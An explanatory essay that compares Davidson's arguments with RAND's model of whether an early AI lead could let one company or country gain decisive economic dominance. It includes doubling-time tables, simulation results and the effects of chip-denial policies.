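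Countries that saw this coming could resist. Davidson's essay sets war aside, and a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, objected that this leaves out nuclear weapons. The American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can't dominate either country. Davidson replied that a large enough economic lead would probably eventually produce the technology to disarm such countries. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast episode, raises the possibility that twice a rival's output could mean a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. Until then, a nuclear-armed latecomer could use its weapons to bargain for a share of space, but most latecomers have none.

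### Whether one company could do it

Davidson thinks it unlikely but surprisingly plausible that a single company could outgrow everyone else. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI. It might gain a lead by automating its own research, then protect that lead by buying most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging competitors.

The company would then have to use its AI to build machines before anyone caught up. Davidson puts the world's productive capital at about $400 trillion, four times the world's yearly output. Suppose the company acquires $1 trillion of capital and has nine months before rivals catch up. If its machines double in number every month, it ends up with $1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion, more than everyone else combined. The result depends heavily on the doubling time.

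| Doubling time | Company's capital after nine months | Time to pass $400 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $512 trillion | 8.6 months |
| 2 months | $23 trillion | 17 months |
| 3 months | $8 trillion | 26 months |
| 1 year | $1.7 trillion | 8.6 years |

Davidson originally bet against monthly doubling, and estimated a doubling time of about a year just after AI matches human abilities. Standard data on American industry also imply that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year, according to Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses government tables of the inputs to each product to calculate how fast machines could reproduce themselves with current production methods. A reader who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), thought that this work shows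 such growth is possible but provides very little evidence of how likely it is.

Davidson later decided that the example should start from a more advanced stage, after AI has rapidly improved its own software. The company would then have much better AI and would have had more time to experiment with robots. This made the scenario more plausible, but Davidson still bet against it. In the version Davidson thought might be most plausible, the company has $250 billion of capital and a six-month lead. Doubling every month over those six months would bring it to only $16 trillion, 4% of what everyone else owns, so its machines would have to double faster and faster.

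The example also keeps everyone else's capital at $400 trillion. If other owners could use the same robot designs, their machines would multiply too, and the company would stay at about 0.25% of the total. The company therefore has to keep its designs secret for nine months while building an industrial base larger than any country's. Governments would have strong reasons to intervene, since that industry could also make weapons.

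### RAND's model of a widening lead

RAND defines a decisive economic advantage as a situation in which feedback keeps widening an early lead, and nothing the follower can do restores the balance in time, short of a large outside shock. The definition doesn't require the leader to want to dominate anyone. The model tracks four gaps between the leader and the follower:

- **Technology:** how productive AI and other technology make each unit of labour.
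- **Deployment:** how widely the economy uses AI.
- **Hardware:** how much physical capacity there is to run it, including chips, data centres and electricity.
- **Capital:** how many other machines and buildings each side has for every worker.

Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so a gap of 0 means the two sides are equal, and a gap of 4.6 means the leader has 100 times as much. After the initial head start has faded, and while hardware is plentiful, two equations describe how technology and deployment change each year:

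change in technology gap = λx × technology gap + β × deployment gap

change in deployment gap = ρ × technology gap + λz × deployment gap

The number λx describes how a technology gap changes by itself. It is negative if the follower's copying tends to close the gap, and positive if better AI helps the leader build still better AI. The number λz describes the same thing for the deployment gap, and RAND assumes it is always negative. The other two numbers link the gaps. β measures how much the leader learns from using AI more widely, and ρ measures how strongly better technology leads to wider use.

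When both λx and λz are negative, the lead grows if

β × ρ > λx × λz

Suppose λx and λz are both −0.2, so that each gap would shrink by about a fifth a year if nothing else affected it. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, which is less than the 0.04 from multiplying λx by λz, and the lead fades. If β and ρ are both 0.3, their product is 0.09 and the lead grows, even though the follower copies just as quickly. If λx is positive, the lead always grows.

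When hardware is scarce, the leader can learn only from the AI it has the hardware to run. If investors also respond quickly to differences in productivity, the lead grows when

β × μ > λx × (λh + μ)

Here μ measures how strongly a lead in income adds to a lead in hardware, and λh measures how quickly the hardware gap closes by itself. If β is 0.3, λx and λh are both −0.2, and μ is 0.05, the left side is 0.015 and the right side is 0.03, so the lead fades. If μ is instead 0.1, the left side is 0.03 and the right side is 0.02, so the lead grows. A shortage of hardware can therefore protect a follower only if the leader reinvests little.

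### What the simulations found

RAND ran 4,000 simulations, each covering 20 years, and chose most of the model's numbers at random from wide ranges. The leader's head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. Capital adjusted quickly in half the runs and slowly in the other half.

The conditions for a fading lead held in about 21% of the runs. In another 28%, the lead was self-reinforcing but grew slowly, and after 20 years the leader's income was on average only about 30% higher than the follower's. In the remaining 51%, the leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's. Lengthening the head start from three months to two years raised the share of runs with this last result from 42% to 60%, but made almost no difference to how often the lead faded.

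| What drove the 100-fold gap | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Technology that improves itself (λx above 0) | 1,942 | 96% |
| Reinvestment in hardware | 80 | 4% |
| Learning from wider use, with plentiful hardware | 2 | 0.1% |

The 51% figure depends on the range RAND chose for λx, so it doesn't estimate how likely dominance is. RAND drew λx uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, which gave about five eighths of the runs a positive value, making a technology gap self-reinforcing. Roughly 78% of those runs ended in a 100-fold gap, compared with about 5% of the others. The 5% figure is more relevant for someone who expects copying to keep pace with AI research.

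The upper limit of 0.50 also depends on how much the follower can copy. RAND started from estimates that automating AI research could make software progress three to six times faster, then assumed that the follower could not copy a quarter of the leader's speed-up. If the follower could copy nearly all of it, the limit would be close to zero.

RAND had no historical data for β and ρ, and chose values between 0 and 1 for both. With both at 0.5, their product is 0.25, more than twice the largest value that λx × λz can take in RAND's ranges when both are negative. With plentiful hardware, the lead would therefore grow in a typical run even if technology spread as fast as RAND's ranges allow. But hardware usually became scarce as the leader used more AI, which helps explain why only two runs reached a 100-fold gap through learning alone.

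### Acting early or late

RAND also tested two policies a follower could adopt after the leader's income had reached five times its own. One, which the report calls full-stack denial, restricts the leader's access to chips and supply chains. The other, ecosystem containment, uses standards and purchasing rules to limit how widely other countries adopt the leader's AI. The table gives the share of 100-fold gaps that each policy prevented within the 20 years.

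| Policy | If technology improves itself | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial, medium | 6% | 68% |
| Full-stack denial, strong | 12% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment, medium | 1% | 15% |
| Ecosystem containment, strong | 1% | 19% |

Delaying denial matters most when technology improves itself. In that case, strong denial prevented about 25% of the 100-fold gaps if it began early, but only 12% if it began at a fivefold gap. Without self-improvement, strong denial worked about equally well across a range of early starting points, while weaker denial lost more of its effect with delay. The right-hand column's figures come from only about 80 runs, so they are less precise than they look.

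A follower can deny the leader chips only if the follower or its allies control part of the supply chain. The Netherlands can do this by withholding lithography machines, but most countries with a fifth of the leader's income control nothing comparable.

### What the model assumes

In RAND's main model, AI is a perfect substitute for human labour. If each AI does the work of two people, a worker with 10 AIs produces as much as 21 people, and a worker with 100 AIs as much as 201, so the hundredth AI adds as much as the first. In reality, people might remain necessary for some tasks, which would limit how much the AIs could add. When RAND relaxed the assumption of perfect substitution, a lead could still become decisive, but the effect of wider deployment could be weaker or stronger, depending on how much AI each side already used.

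The numbers in each run also stay constant for 20 years, but a follower might copy faster as the gap widened, because there would be more to copy and more to gain. RAND notes that the gap could then become very large but finite instead of growing endlessly. The model also leaves out trade in goods, new alliances and other political reactions, and it assumes that AI stays under its owners' control.

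RAND's model leaves out trade, which matters a lot for a comparison with Davidson. A German factory full of American-designed robots is central to Davidson's case that knowledge would spread. The model could represent that factory only as a slightly more negative λx or λz.

### When there is nothing left to copy

Davidson's argument about resources and RAND's model imply very different outcomes once technology stops improving and everyone has the same knowledge. RAND's model doesn't include such a limit, but its equations imply what would happen at one. With no technology gap and nothing left to learn, only reinvestment could keep the leader ahead in hardware. In RAND's ranges, the reinvestment effect, μ, is at most 0.1, and the hardware gap's tendency to close on its own is at least as strong, so reinvestment alone can't make the gap grow.

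If λh is −0.2, μ is 0.05 and capital adjusts quickly, the logarithm of the gap halves about every 4.6 years. A leader with 100 times as much hardware as the follower would have 10 times as much after 4.6 years and about three times as much after 9.2. The gap closes because the follower can build more hardware.

| | Davidson's first argument | Davidson's resource argument | RAND's model |
|---|---|---|---|
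| What widens the lead | Larger economies grow faster | Early claims on unclaimed resources | Self-improving AI, learning and reinvestment |
| How copying helps | Products, published ideas and foreign factories spread technology | It equalises technology but not holdings | It makes λx more negative |
| What happens once knowledge is equal | Others catch up | The leader keeps what it claimed | The hardware gap shrinks |

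A leader could still use a temporary lead of the kind RAND describes to acquire things that nobody can make more of. If those things already have owners, the leader has to pay for them. Sunlight in space has no owner, so a leader could claim it during its lead without paying the late owners anything.
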